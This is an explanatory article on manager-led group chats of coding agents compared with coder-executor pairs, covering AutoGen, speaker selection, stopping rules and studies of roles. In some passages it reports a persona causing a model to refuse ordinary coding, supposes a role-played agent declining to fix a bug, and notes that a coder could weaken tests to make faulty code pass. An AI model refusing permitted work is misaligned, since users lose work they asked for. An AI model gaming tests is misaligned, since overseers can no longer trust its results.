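# Manager-led group chats of specialised agents for code generation, compared with a pair of agents

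## From one coding agent to a managed group

In a manager-led group chat, several AI agents work on one task in a single conversation. Each agent has its own role, all of them read the same messages, and a component called the manager picks which agent writes next. Developers use this arrangement for many kinds of work. In code generation, for example, one agent writes a program, another runs it, and a third looks for mistakes. The simpler alternative is a pair, in which one agent writes code and the other runs it. Both designs became widely known through AutoGen, an open-source framework that Microsoft Research and several universities introduced in 2023. The case for the larger group depends on whether its extra agents improve the code enough to justify the cost of running them.

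### What an agent is

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. It can write a program but cannot run it, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next unless other software feeds the earlier text back in. An agent is a model combined with software that supplies these missing abilities. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of coding agents, calls that software the harness and counts tools, memory, execution loops and sandboxes (isolated environments where a program can run without affecting the rest of the machine) among its parts.

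*AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the framework, defines an agent more broadly, as an entity with a specific role that can exchange messages with other agents and keeps a record of what it has sent and received. Its replies may come from a language model, a tool, a person, or some mixture of these, so a system with four agents may contain only two or three language models.

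### The pair

AutoGen came with two ready-made agents: an assistant with a language model behind it, and a "user proxy", which stands in for the human user and can run code. Together they make a pair of coder and executor, and they work in a loop:

1. The user's task reaches the coder as a message.
2. The coder's language model replies with a program.
3. The executor takes the code out of the message, runs it, and sends back the output, including any error.
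4. The coder's model reads that output along with everything that came before, and either writes a corrected program or declares the task finished.

Suppose someone wants the median order value from a spreadsheet. The coder can't see the file at first, so it writes a script that guesses the column name, "price". The executor runs the script and returns an error saying that no such column exists. The coder then writes a script to print the column names, followed by one that uses the right name and prints a number. The coder then ends the chat.

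In the design that Wu and colleagues describe, two agents need no separate controller because each automatically replies to the sender of any message it receives until a stopping condition holds. The assistant's default instructions, written in plain English, tell it to fix the code and try again if the result contains an error, and to reply with the word "TERMINATE" once everything is done. Other controls, such as a cap on the number of automatic replies, are written in Python. A developer can also have the user proxy ask a person for input, in which case the person's answer normally goes back to the assistant in place of program output.

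In the usual pair, only the coder is a language model. The executor runs the code it receives and reports the result without judging the code. The pair therefore amounts to one language model that can execute code, and an experiment on a "single agent" with code execution is also an experiment on the pair. Framework design has likewise moved the loop between coder and executor into a single agent. According to Microsoft's migration guide, an agent in AutoGen's successor by default keeps calling its tools until it can return a final answer.

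The equivalence has limits. If a developer puts a person or a second language model behind the executor, the feedback includes judgement as well as program output, and single-agent results no longer apply directly. Present-day coding agents also tend to do more than execute code. They search files, edit them in place and use a command line. Their results show what a well-equipped pair can do, which may be much more than the 2023 version could.

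Even the 2023 version did well in its first tests, which were in mathematics. Wu and colleagues ran the two built-in agents on 120 randomly chosen problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and then on the whole test set. On the 120 problems, the pair beat every alternative they tried, including the language model GPT-4 alone, ChatGPT with its own code interpreter, and a multi-agent debate system, which did worse than GPT-4 alone. This is only one comparison on one kind of task, but access to an interpreter helped there and additional debaters did not, so the pair is a strong baseline for larger groups.

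The pair's weakness is that a program can run without errors and still be wrong. If the spreadsheet includes cancelled orders, the script may wrongly count them in its result. The executor then has no error to report, so only the coder can notice the problem, and the coder made the assumption that caused it.

### What a group chat adds

A group chat adds more role profiles, a shared transcript and a manager to the pair. A role profile is the name, description, instructions, tools and permissions that distinguish one agent from another. Besides the coder and the executor, a programming group might have a critic, which gives feedback on code or plans but does not write the final program. Fu and colleagues also list planners and testers among the common roles. The same model can fill several roles under different instructions.

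The *GroupChat* documentation page of AG2, which split off from AutoGen in 2024, still describes the original mechanism. The manager selects an agent, the agent sends the manager a message, and the manager broadcasts it to all the other agents before selecting again. The chat stops when an agent sends an agreed closing phrase or the number of rounds reaches a limit. The manager can select agents in a fixed order or ask a language model who should go next; the original design asks a model by default.

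In the spreadsheet example, the manager can give a critic the next turn after the script has run without errors. The critic might ask whether cancelled orders belong in the median. The coder reads the question in the same conversation and revises the script, and the executor runs it again. Mutual correction of this kind is the main promised benefit of a group chat, and a pair lacks it. Only experiments can show how often a critic catches such faults and how often it objects to correct code.

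AG2 recommends giving each agent a short description for the manager to use when choosing between agents, since an agent's full instructions may not suit this purpose well. The other agents receive these descriptions only if the developer turns on introductions, a message sent to the group before the chat begins that lists each agent's name and role. Without it, the coder may have no information that a critic exists until the critic's first message.

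"Shared transcript" is also a slightly loose description of the software. In Microsoft's current version of group chat, the agents connect only to the manager, which Microsoft calls the orchestrator. Each agent keeps its own record of the conversation, and the orchestrator updates every record before the next turn. Every member therefore still works from the full history, including failed programs and mistaken reviews. This gives a critic the context for a useful objection, but it also makes the agents repeatedly process the same text and exposes every agent to the others' errors.

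AG2 uses "group chat" only for more than two agents, whereas one of Microsoft's examples has only a writer and a reviewer. Three or more is the more useful threshold for a comparison with pairs, because otherwise a coder and an executor with a manager between them would count as both a pair and a group chat.

### Pipelines and helper agents

In a fixed pipeline, each role acts once, in a set order. Microsoft (2026), announcing version 1.0 of its Agent Framework, gave an example in which a copywriter drafts a tagline, a reviewer comments on it, and the run ends without a revision. Microsoft's documentation for group chat uses the same two roles, but the reviewer finds a slogan too abstract, the copywriter rewrites it, and the reviewer approves the new version. For code, the difference is whether a fault found late can go back to the agent that can fix it.

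With helper agents, a main agent stays in charge throughout and calls another agent as a program calls a function, sending a request and getting an answer back. The repository page for Microsoft's *AutoGen* shows a general assistant that can call on a mathematics expert and a chemistry expert. Each expert works from the request it receives, and the two never talk to each other or share a transcript.

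Managers also differ in how much they do. The manager of an ordinary group chat picks speakers and may decide when to stop. Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) describes a related design called Magentic, in which the manager writes a plan, assigns the work, checks progress after each round and replans if the team stalls. These designs can overlap with others. For example, a group chat in which each agent speaks once in a fixed order is effectively a pipeline. Researchers often call all of them "multi-agent systems", so it helps to check which design an experiment used before applying its result to a group chat.

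### AutoGen and its successors

The 2023 paper presents the group chat as one option among several. Wu and colleagues built their framework around agents that reply to one another, and added the manager for conversations whose order a developer cannot fix in advance. They tested a group of four against a pair in one small experiment. Microsoft now credits AutoGen, its own framework, with pioneering the group chat, and the design did spread well beyond the original software.

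The project then split. On 11 November 2024, AG2 announced that AutoGen was "evolving" into AG2 under a new organisation with open governance. Three days later, Microsoft's *Clearing Up AutoGen Fork Confusion* (2024) said that the official project was still Microsoft's and that nobody at the company was involved in the forks, which were independent versions built from the same code. Microsoft had also lost administrative access to "pyautogen", a package developers used to install AutoGen, so anyone who installed it after the split got software unconnected to Microsoft's repository. Both sides had some claim to continuity. Microsoft wrote that most of the original team was still working on its version, while AG2 lists Chi Wang and Qingyun Wu, who both co-wrote the 2023 paper, as its project administrators.

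Microsoft redesigned AutoGen in January 2025. Version 0.4 replaced the single GroupChat class with separate classes for taking turns in rotation and for selecting a speaker. Microsoft (2025) said these covered everything the old class could do. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced the Agent Framework, which combines AutoGen's ways of coordinating agents with Semantic Kernel, the company's toolkit for connecting language models to business software. Most of the investment would go to the new framework, but AutoGen would still be supported, and VentureBeat quoted a promise of continued bug fixes, security patches and stability updates.

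Microsoft describes AutoGen as in maintenance mode and "community managed", with no new features to come, and sends new users to the Agent Framework, which keeps the group chat. The framework reached version 1.0 in April 2026, and in July Microsoft declared group chat stable in both programming environments the framework supports, Python and .NET.

AG2 has moved further from the original group chat. AG2's *Release History* explains that the code descended from AutoGen, including GroupChat, is now called AG2 Classic and receives only critical and security fixes. The actively developed version, from 1.0 onwards, is a redesign in which agents communicate through channels on a central hub. The four built-in channel types include a round-robin discussion and a "workflow", which is the nearest equivalent to the old group chat. AG2's *Migration · Group Chat* guide shows how to convert a group chat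 into a workflow. The developer specifies in advance which agent follows which, and under what conditions, and the hub enforces the order. A language model can still affect the route, for example by calling a tool that sends the work to a security reviewer.

"AutoGen" in a paper's title or methods may therefore refer to any of several quite different programs. Early experiments used software that neither project is still extending, but their results can be relevant to the group chat as a design if the researchers report the roles, the model and the rule for choosing speakers.

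### Benchmarks and pass rates

Much of the evidence on coding agents comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic tests. A system's pass rate is the share of tasks for which its work passes the tests, usually with one attempt per task. Three benchmarks come up repeatedly.

- LiveCodeBench measures whether a system can solve recent programming-contest problems, with release dates that let researchers exclude problems a model could have met in training.
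- SWE-bench Verified measures whether a system can fix real reported issues in existing Python projects; it has 500 tasks, which human reviewers screened.
- Terminal-Bench measures whether an agent can complete whole jobs at a computer's command line, such as building software or configuring a server.

A group's pass rate means little without a single-agent baseline, which is the pass rate of one agent with the same model and tools on the same tasks. If that baseline is already 95%, the group can improve on it by at most five percentage points.

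## How the manager chooses the next speaker

A coder and an executor alternate. Once a critic joins them, a new program can go either to the critic for review or straight to the executor, so the manager must choose the next speaker after every message. A poor choice can change the answer the user gets.

### The manager's loop

Microsoft's *Selector Group Chat*, the guide to AutoGen's model-driven group chat, places the stopping test after each broadcast, which gives this algorithm:

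1. Put the user's task in the shared transcript.
2. Select one agent.
3. Ask that agent for a reply and wait until it arrives.
4. Broadcast the reply to all the other agents.
5. Test the stopping condition. If it holds, return the transcript. If not, go back to step 2.

When a language model selects the next speaker, step 2 is a separate model call. Its input is the candidates' names and descriptions and the conversation so far, with the sender's name before each message. Its output should be one name. The input doesn't normally include the agents' full instructions. AG2 includes them only for an agent that has no description. A critic described only as "helpful assistant" may therefore never get a turn, however careful its instructions are.

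A model asked to choose the next speaker may add an explanation that mentions two agents, or describe the next step without naming anyone. AG2 Classic handles this in a private chat between a selector, which proposes a name, and a validator, which checks the answer. If the validator finds several names, it sends the selector rules in order of priority: choose the name that the text uses for its own speaker, then the name it calls "next", and otherwise the first name in the text. If it finds no name, it sends the same rules with a list of the accepted names. By default, the manager allows two retries. If those fail, it gives the turn to the next agent in the developer's list.

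This fallback keeps the chat going, but it can send unreviewed code straight to the executor. This happens if selection fails after the engineer's message and the executor follows the engineer in the list. The validator also checks only that the answer is a valid name, so it accepts "Executor" even when the critic should have gone first.

### Selection rules and transition graphs

Developers can replace the model call with another rule, or limit the names it can return.

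| Rule | Cost | What it guarantees | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-chosen | At least one extra model call per turn | The speaker is a member of the group | The model misjudges the state of the work, or two descriptions overlap |
| Round robin | No selection call, but some agents use turns with nothing to add | Every agent speaks, in a known order | The next agent in line is the wrong one for the latest message |
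| Random | No selection call | Nothing about the order | The executor may get a turn before any code exists |
| Chosen by a human | A person's attention on every turn | A person makes every choice | Long runs, and runs that nobody is watching |
| Programmed function | The developer's time, but no model call | The same conditions lead to the same speaker | Situations the developer didn't foresee |
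| Transition graph | The developer's time, plus a model call wherever several agents may follow | No forbidden transition happens | The model chooses badly among the permitted agents |

Round robin ignores the content of the messages. In an example from AG2's *Orchestration Patterns*, a triage agent has instructions to send technical questions to a technical agent, but a general agent gets the turn because it is second in the list. In a programming group, the order engineer, critic, executor puts a review before every run and returns to the engineer after an error. But if the critic objects, the executor still goes next and runs the rejected program.

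A programmed function can react to such events. AG2 gives one for a group with an engineer, an executor and a scientist. If the engineer's message contains a Python code block, the executor goes next. If the executor reports exit code 1, which signals an error, the turn returns to the engineer; otherwise it passes to the scientist. The function is quick and predictable but misses some cases. The engineer's instructions allow shell scripts as well as Python, but the function checks only for Python, so a message with just a shell script sends the turn back to the engineer. If a program fails with exit code 2, the turn passes to the scientist as if the program had succeeded.

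A transition graph gives the developer more control than letting the model choose the next speaker freely, but less than writing a function to choose. In AG2, the graph is a dictionary that lists which agents may speak after each agent, and the selection model receives only those names. For code generation, the developer could allow only the critic to speak after the engineer. The critic may then object or approve, so the graph would have to allow both the engineer and the executor to speak next, and the model would still have to choose between them.

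Developers can also mix the rules. In Microsoft's software, a selection function can name an agent in some situations and return nothing in others, leaving the choice to the model. Microsoft suggests considering a function once the selection prompt contains several conditions for each agent. A programming group could sensibly fix the order of review and execution in code and use the model for open questions, such as whether an objection should go to the engineer or the user.

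The agents can help by naming the next speaker. *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) argues that models predict the next speaker well when the current one gives an explicit cue, and less well when anyone might reasonably speak. In *Who Speaks Next?*, Nonomura and Mori (2024) built a group without a manager to play a murder-mystery game. If a message addressed a particular agent, that agent spoke next. Otherwise, each agent rated the importance of what it had to say from 0 to 9, and the one with the highest rating spoke. Passing the turn to the agent addressed significantly reduced breakdowns in the dialogue. A detective game is very different from programming, and the ratings need a model call from every agent on every turn. But having a critic end its review with "Engineer, please compare the dates" takes almost no extra computation.

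### Role-play and task-based prompts

Wu and colleagues tried two ways of wording the prompt for choosing the next speaker. One presents the choice as role play, as the default prompt in AG2 Classic does. That prompt opens with "You are in a role play game" and includes a list of the roles, the conversation, and a request to choose the next role to play. The other is task-based and puts the role information, the chat history and the next speaker's task into a single prompt.

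With a role-play prompt, the model continues a scene, and a critic is a natural next speaker after an engineer has shown some code. A task-based prompt focuses the model on the job. If the job is to calculate a profit and save it, the engineer and the executor look useful, but the request gives no reason to choose the critic. This may be why the role-play prompt led to more successes in the 2023 pilot. Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to better attention to the conversation and the roles.

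That pilot used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so its result may not hold for current models. Microsoft's sample prompt is closer to the task-based design, with instructions to select an agent for the next task and to make sure the planner has assigned work before the others begin. Microsoft also recommends a simple prompt for smaller models, which may not be able to follow a separate condition for each speaker.

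### The share-price conversation

One of the sample tasks from Wu and colleagues is to calculate how much someone would earn by buying 200 Apple shares at the lowest price of the last 30 days and selling them at the highest, and to save the result to a file. Their group had a user proxy for human input, an engineer, a critic and an executor.

The conversation below is an illustration with invented prices, not a record of their experiment. Suppose the shares start at $185, peak at $200 on day 5, fall to a low of $180 on day 20, and recover to $190 on day 26.

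1. **Engineer.** The manager selects the engineer because the task needs code and none exists yet. The engineer writes a program that downloads the prices, subtracts the lowest from the highest, multiplies the difference by 200 and saves the result.
2. **Critic.** The critic notices that the program never compares the dates. If the high came before the low, nobody could have bought at the low and then sold at the high. It asks the user what to calculate in that case.
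3. **User proxy.** The manager selects the user proxy because the question is for the user. The person behind it answers that the sale should be at the highest price after the low.
4. **Engineer.** The new program finds the date of the low and looks for the highest price from that date onwards.
5. **Critic.** The critic approves the change and asks the executor to run the program.
6. **Executor.** The program prints both dates and a profit of $2,000, and saves the file.
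7. **Critic.** The dates are in the right order, so the critic writes "TERMINATE" and the manager ends the chat.

The first program would have reported a profit of $4,000. The question to the user also mattered, because someone could reasonably have meant the best trade of the whole month instead, which was to buy at $185 on day 1 and sell at $200 on day 5 for a profit of $3,000.

If the manager instead picks the executor after the engineer's first message, the program runs without an error, prints $4,000 and saves it. If the engineer speaks next, it sees a successful run and a plausible number, and may well close the chat. In that case, the critic never speaks and the user gets twice the correct figure. If the manager picks the critic after the run, the group can still recover, because the corrected program will overwrite the file. A review after the run would be too late for a program that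 sends emails or deletes records.

The manager could also pick the executor right after the critic objects. The executor in AG2's example looks for code in the last three messages, so an executor with that setting would find and run the rejected program. A simple transition graph can't prevent this without also blocking the run after the critic's approval, because the turn passes from critic to executor in both cases. A programmed function can allow the run only if the critic's latest message contains an agreed approval phrase.

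### Managers that plan and track progress

A manager that only picks speakers has to work out from the transcript what the group has done and what remains. *Magentic-One* (2024) introduced a Microsoft system whose manager keeps written records, called ledgers, and directs four agents that browse the web, handle files, write code and run code. On three benchmarks, the system was statistically competitive with the leading systems of the time.

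Before the other agents start, the manager fills in a fact sheet. *AgentX* (2025) says the sheet covers the facts given, facts to look up, facts to derive, and educated guesses. The manager then writes a plan, using the agents' descriptions to decide what each can do, and gives the fact sheet and plan to every agent involved. *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025) says the manager writes a new plan after several consecutive rounds without progress.

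Planning can expose an error early, but it also gives the manager's own errors more influence. On the share task, the assumption that "the high comes after the low" would belong under educated guesses, where another agent could see that nobody had checked it. But if the manager failed to notice the assumption, it might plan to subtract the lowest price from the highest, and every agent, including the critic, would receive the faulty plan.

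*MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a system for mathematical research with a more rigid ledger, in which each entry has an ID, a task, an owner and a status. Automated checks ensure that every pending task has an owner and that the manager can trace what is blocking progress. The design is meant to stop agents from using vague language to claim progress they haven't made. A coding group could use the same structure to record that version two of a program still needs a review, so the manager wouldn't have to infer this from a long conversation.

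### Tests of speaker selection

*Beyond Frameworks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared several speaking orders using GPT-4o agents that each held a different piece of evidence. The agents either predicted where a hospital patient would go after discharge or checked a factual claim. With the other settings held constant, the agents were more accurate in all four comparisons when they spoke in a fixed order rather than a random one, by about 13 percentage points on the patient task and by 2 to 7 points on fact-checking.

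One study tested an "instructor", a manager that chose which agents spoke and in what order. When the chosen agents spoke one at a time, the instructor's groups scored 58.8% on the patient task and 85.4% on fact-checking, compared with 59.8% and 84.4% for the best groups with a fixed order. The instructor's groups used far fewer tokens, but the instructor also summarised the discussion and decided when to stop, so the reduction can't all be attributed to speaker selection. Agents that chose for themselves when to speak, and to whom, scored only 50.8% on the patient task and processed about 348,000 input tokens per case, compared with fewer than 5,000 in the instructor's group.

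These results suggest that a fixed order is a good default when every agent holds evidence the others need. In programming, however, the most useful next speaker often depends on whether the last program worked.

*Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the coding case. The researchers trained a selector by reinforcement learning, rewarding good results and penalising computation. One of their four test sets requires the agents to build software from a written description, and its score combines completeness, executability and consistency.

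Training the selector can improve its choices substantially, but not reliably for every group of agents. When all the agents used the large model Llama-3.1-405B, training raised the software score from 0.626 to 0.770. With Llama-3.1-8B, the score rose only from 0.698 to 0.725, and with a mixture of small models it fell from 0.665 to 0.627. For a mixture of large models, the average score across all four test sets rose from 0.689 to 0.773. Training the selector doesn't change the agents themselves, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, points out that their existing skills limit the gains. For example, giving the critic a turn at the right moment doesn't help if the critic fails to notice the dates.

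Another approach uses fixed rules for the easy choices and a trained model for the rest. Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Orchestrator*, tried this with 21 agents that repair formal descriptions of planning problems until a validator accepts the resulting plan. There are three rules:

- If no formal description of the problem exists yet, call the agent that handles empty or broken ones.
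- If the description contains a syntax error, call the syntax-repair agent.
- If the plan is valid, stop.

These rules settled about a third of the decisions, and a small trained model made the others. On PlanBench, a collection of planning problems, the combination solved 94.9%, compared with 91.6% when GPT-5-mini was the manager and 97.8% when Gemini-3-Flash was. The combination needed 2.2 model calls per problem, while GPT-5-mini needed 4.8 and Gemini-3-Flash needed 3.7. When Mangannavar and colleagues left some kinds of problem out of the training data, the success rate on those kinds was up to about 8 percentage points lower.

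A small selector can evidently do well when a validator supplies precise errors. Compilers and tests give similar feedback on code, although they rarely check everything the user wants. None of these three experiments compares a hand-written function with a model for choosing the speaker in a coding group chat, which is the choice developers using AutoGen or AG2 Classic face.

### Stopping rules

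In *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026), the manager chooses at each step either to call another agent or to end the task with the work done so far. Most group chats instead use a separate test to decide when to stop.

The simplest way to end the chat is with a keyword. A keyword is easy to check for, but it depends on an agent's judgement that the work is finished. In Microsoft's sample, any message that contains "TERMINATE" ends the chat, so a critic could end it by writing "don't write TERMINATE yet". Microsoft reduces this risk by putting the word only in the planner's instructions.

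A round limit guarantees that the chat will end, whatever state the program is in. AG2 Classic defaults to ten rounds. The seven-turn share conversation fits within that limit, but two more bugs, each needing a correction, a review and another run, would exceed it. Microsoft's sample stops at the keyword or after 25 messages, whichever comes first.

Passing the tests is a better reason to stop, because it depends on what the program does. In AG2 Classic, a selection function can end the chat by returning no speaker, so a developer can have it do this once the executor reports that all tests have passed. The tests still have to cover the relevant case. The first share program would pass a test in which prices rise all month but fail one in which the high comes before the low. A round limit is still needed in case the program never passes. Mangannavar and colleagues stopped after ten steps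 if the validator had not accepted a plan.

A manager can also learn when to stop. The selector that Dang and colleagues trained could end a run by choosing a "terminator" agent. With large models, it learned to stop earlier. With small ones, it used about as many agents as before and saved tokens mainly by choosing agents that used fewer of them. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains a separate controller to predict after each step, partly from how far the answers already agree, whether further agent turns are worth the delay. For code, agreement is a weaker reason to stop than passing a good test, since an engineer and a careless critic could agree on a wrong answer.

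## What dividing the roles changes

The manager can only choose among the agents that a developer has set up. In many coding groups, every agent runs on the same language model, so the critic and the coder have the same programming knowledge from training. Any difference between them comes from their role profiles, which can change the instructions an agent follows, the tools and permissions it has, and the information it sees.

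Giving agents different instructions, tools and information could improve the code in different ways. Instructions can focus a model on one job. A model that has to write a program and check it for security holes in the same reply may check less thoroughly. Tools can supply facts that a model can't reliably work out from text, such as what a program prints, and permissions limit the damage a bad program can do. An agent can also be given information the others lack, or be kept from reading an argument that might mislead it.

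### The Writer and the Safeguard

Wu and colleagues tested divided roles in their version of OptiGuide, a system that answers supply-chain questions by writing and running code. For example, a coffee company might ask how its costs would change if a supplier could no longer ship to one of its roasteries. OptiGuide adds that restriction to a mathematical model of the supply chain, solves it again and reports the change in cost.

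Three agents divide the work. The Commander takes the question and asks the Writer for code, then sends the code to the Safeguard, which checks it for malicious commands and information leaks. If the Safeguard clears the code, the Commander runs it and the Writer explains the result. If the Safeguard objects or the code fails, the Commander returns the code to the Writer with details of the problem.

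Besides their job descriptions, the agents differ in what they can do and what information they have. Only the Commander runs code. The Writer's instructions, which AG2 reproduces, tell it to write Python and explain the solver's results, and they include the project's source code and documentation. The Commander keeps a record of the user's earlier questions and shares that context with the other two, which otherwise have separate memories.

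To find out whether the division mattered, Wu and colleagues gave the writing and the safeguarding to a single agent. They ran both designs on 100 coding tasks, half of them unsafe, and compared F1 scores for spotting unsafe code. F1 combines precision (P), the share of flagged programs that really are unsafe, with recall (R), the share of unsafe programs that the system flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

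Separating the roles raised F1 by 8% with GPT-4 and by 35% with GPT-3.5-turbo.

This result measures how well the system screens programs for safety, not whether they are correct. A harmless program that calculated the wrong cost would still count as a success, and a system that rejected all 100 tasks would score 0.67 without answering any questions. GPT-4, the stronger model, also gained much less, perhaps because it was already better at doing both jobs at once.

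The experiment also doesn't show which part of the division helped. The Safeguard has its own instructions and memory, and it reads the code in a separate model call. A single agent might have closed some of the gap if it had been called a second time and told to recheck its code.

### Roles from the software company

Many groups of coding agents take their roles from human software teams, a practice that four systems from 2023 did much to establish. Self-Collaboration had ChatGPT act as an analyst, a coder and a tester. ChatDev imitated a whole company. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) lists its roles as chief executive, chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer and tester, guided by a structured chain of chats. MetaGPT included a product manager and an architect, and its agents exchanged structured documents instead of chatting freely. AgentCoder had no managers, only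 a programmer, an agent that designed tests and an agent that ran them. The test designer didn't see the program, so mistakes in the program couldn't influence the tests.

Researchers usually measure a role's contribution by removing the role and running the system again. Lyu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *CAM*, argue that this is too coarse, because one agent's output mixes several items of unequal value. They split MetaGPT's planning documents into 12 items. For problems that MetaGPT had solved, they replaced one or more items with plausible but wrong versions and checked whether the final program still passed its tests.

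They did this with three models on four sets of problems. The problem statement and the data structures ranked among the five most important items in all 12 combinations of model and problem set, and the technical approach in ten. The list of output files and the notes shared between modules never ranked in the top five.

Damaging an item only shows how heavily the later agents rely on it. Lyu and colleagues also tried leaving out the least important items, which comes closer to removing a role. With GPT-4o-mini, dropping four of the 12 items raised the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, by a relative 3.6% and cut the tokens in the intermediate documents by a quarter. On harder competition problems, dropping four lowered the pass rate by a relative 9% to 18%, depending on the model, but this was a loss of only one or two percentage points because MetaGPT solved only about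 a tenth of those problems to begin with.

The analyst and architect therefore seem to help mainly by providing a clear problem statement and a sound design. These results don't show that separate agents have to write them. Extra documents also create more places for mistakes. Lyu and colleagues traced 83 of 100 failed MetaGPT runs to a flaw in an intermediate output, and correcting the flaw by hand fixed 78 of them.

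### Persona wording

A role's instructions often open with a persona, such as "You are a senior software engineer". *Principled Personas* (2025) sets a modest standard that a model given an expert persona suited to the task should perform at least as well as one given no persona. In recent coding experiments, models with expert personas have not always met this standard.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested 12 personas on six models. On MT-Bench, where a language model marks answers out of ten, expert personas improved the scores for tasks such as extracting information from a text but lowered the coding score by 0.65 points. Two of the models were trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and their coding scores rose with every persona, including experts in writing and the humanities, so programming expertise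 can't explain the gain. Hu and colleagues think the longer prompt itself triggers more reasoning in these models.

Personas may change a model's standards more easily than its skill. In the same study, a "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a collection of attempts to extract harmful answers, from 53.2% to 70.9%. OptiGuide's Safeguard had a similar job, which may help explain why separating that role worked.

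*The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (Salomon, Israel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, with its main hypotheses registered in advance. The researchers wrote biographies for three personas, two engineers and a research librarian. They ran each of 12 programming tasks five times with each persona and five times without one.

| Persona | Claude Opus 4.8: share of tests passed | Claude Opus 4.8: change in length | GPT-5.5: share of tests passed | GPT-5.5: change in length |
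|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | | 0.97 | |
| Engineer who values structure | 0.87 | +16% | 0.96 | −3% |
| Engineer who values brevity | 0.90 | −30% | 0.96 | −25% |
| Research librarian | 0.67 | −20% | 0.95 | −9% |

Neither engineer persona raised the share of tests passed, but the models did so well without one that there was little room for improvement. Answer length changed much more. The second engineer's biography described his code as usually short, so the models may have followed that hint.

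The librarian was a control, and her biography didn't mention coding. Yet 55 of Claude's 60 responses included an in-character disclaimer, such as a statement that the writer was not a software developer, and 12 contained no code. GPT-5.5 produced no such disclaimers or refusals. Salomon and colleagues counted these only after noticing them, so the finding is exploratory, but the drop in Claude's score is large.

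In a group chat, an agent cast as a "product manager" may decline to fix a bug because product managers don't program. Changing the underlying model could make this problem appear or disappear. A profile that spells out the task, such as "check that the sale comes after the purchase, and correct the code if it doesn't", makes the agent's behaviour depend less on how the model interprets the role.

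### Roles and subtasks

If a job title changes little, agents with different titles may produce much the same thing. In *MoRSE*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap using the small model Qwen3-4B on SRDD, a collection of written software requirements. They converted each agent's prompt and output into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of agents in a team. A value near 1 means the texts are almost alike.

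In MacNet, a system whose agents differ only in their role prompts, the outputs were more alike than the prompts, with median similarity rising by 0.14 to nearly 1. Adding a review stage made no difference. Li and colleagues then built a team in which a planner gave each agent its own subtask. They use "role" to mean a reusable function, such as carrying out a step, and "subtask" to mean a particular piece of work, such as writing the code that reads a file. With separate subtasks, similarity fell from 0.75 for the prompts to 0.60 for the outputs.

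The teams with overlapping outputs also performed worse, although high similarity isn't always a fault, since a coder that corrects one line of a program should return almost the same program. With Qwen3-4B, 67.0% of the single model's programs ran from start to finish, compared with 61.8% for MacNet, 58.3% for ChatDev's chain of chats and 77.0% for the team with subtasks. With the larger Gemma-4-31B, the single model reached 94.0%, MacNet and ChatDev's chain both reached 90.0%, and the team with subtasks reached 95.7%. On a smaller held-out set of tasks, the team with subtasks did slightly worse than the single Gemma model.

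Dividing the work evidently did more than handing out titles, but the stronger model again had less to gain.

Li and colleagues then trained small sets of additional weights for different roles and subtasks, so the agents no longer ran on exactly the same model. On the held-out tasks, this raised the share of Qwen3-4B's programs that ran from 72.5% to 86.3%. A single set shared by all the agents raised it to 82.5%, so most of the improvement came from training in general rather than from specialisation.

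### Tools and permissions

Wu and colleagues compared a tool with an instruction in a chess game. A board agent checked every move against the rules and made the player try again if the move was illegal. When they removed the board agent and instead told the players to make sure all moves were legal, illegal moves disrupted the games. In programming, a compiler or test runner does the board agent's job, and asking a coder to "make sure the code works" is a poor substitute.

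They also found that CAMEL, an earlier system of role-playing agents, failed on most problems mainly because it couldn't run tools or code, and concluded that role play alone is not enough. This supports giving agents an executor, but a pair already has one. A developer can also give the coder a compiler or a search tool without adding another agent.

A better reason to separate agents is that each can have different permissions. In OptiGuide, the Writer can't run its own code, and the Commander runs it only after the Safeguard has cleared it. A developer could also let only the tester edit the tests, so that the coder couldn't make a faulty program pass by weakening them. Such limits don't improve the coder's first draft, and they work only if the software enforces them, because the coder can more easily ignore a written instruction.

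### Shared transcripts and finished artifacts

An extra agent can help by doing little more than supplying information. In a test on simulated household tasks, Wu and colleagues added an agent that stated basic facts, such as the need to pick up an object before examining it. It did so at the start and whenever the main agent repeated an action three times. The average success rate rose from 54% to 69%. However, the researchers had chosen the facts by studying failed attempts, and they could have put them in the main agent's instructions instead.

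The harder choice is how much of the conversation each agent should see. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *MACGEN*, tested this with a team that writes secure code:

1. A planner writes a plan, and a coder produces a draft from it.
2. A security advisor reads the task, the plan and the draft, and writes security guidelines for that particular program.
3. The coder writes the program using the plan and the guidelines.
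4. A reviewer checks separately whether the program works and whether it follows the guidelines, and returns any faults to the coder.

Each agent receives only finished artifacts, such as the plan or the guidelines. In a second version, the agents also receive the context from earlier stages, including intermediate reasoning. Yu and colleagues compared the two versions on CWEval, which has 119 short coding tasks, and BaxBench, which has 392 tasks that require a working server application. The scores below are the percentage of programs that both worked and passed the security tests.

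| Benchmark and model | One direct prompt | Team with shared context | Team with artifacts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval, GPT-4o-mini | 46.22 | 46.22 | 66.39 |
| CWEval, GPT-4o | 50.42 | 68.91 | 70.59 |
| BaxBench, GPT-4o-mini | 10.76 | 19.64 | 21.94 |
| BaxBench, GPT-4o | 21.17 | 22.45 | 31.12 |

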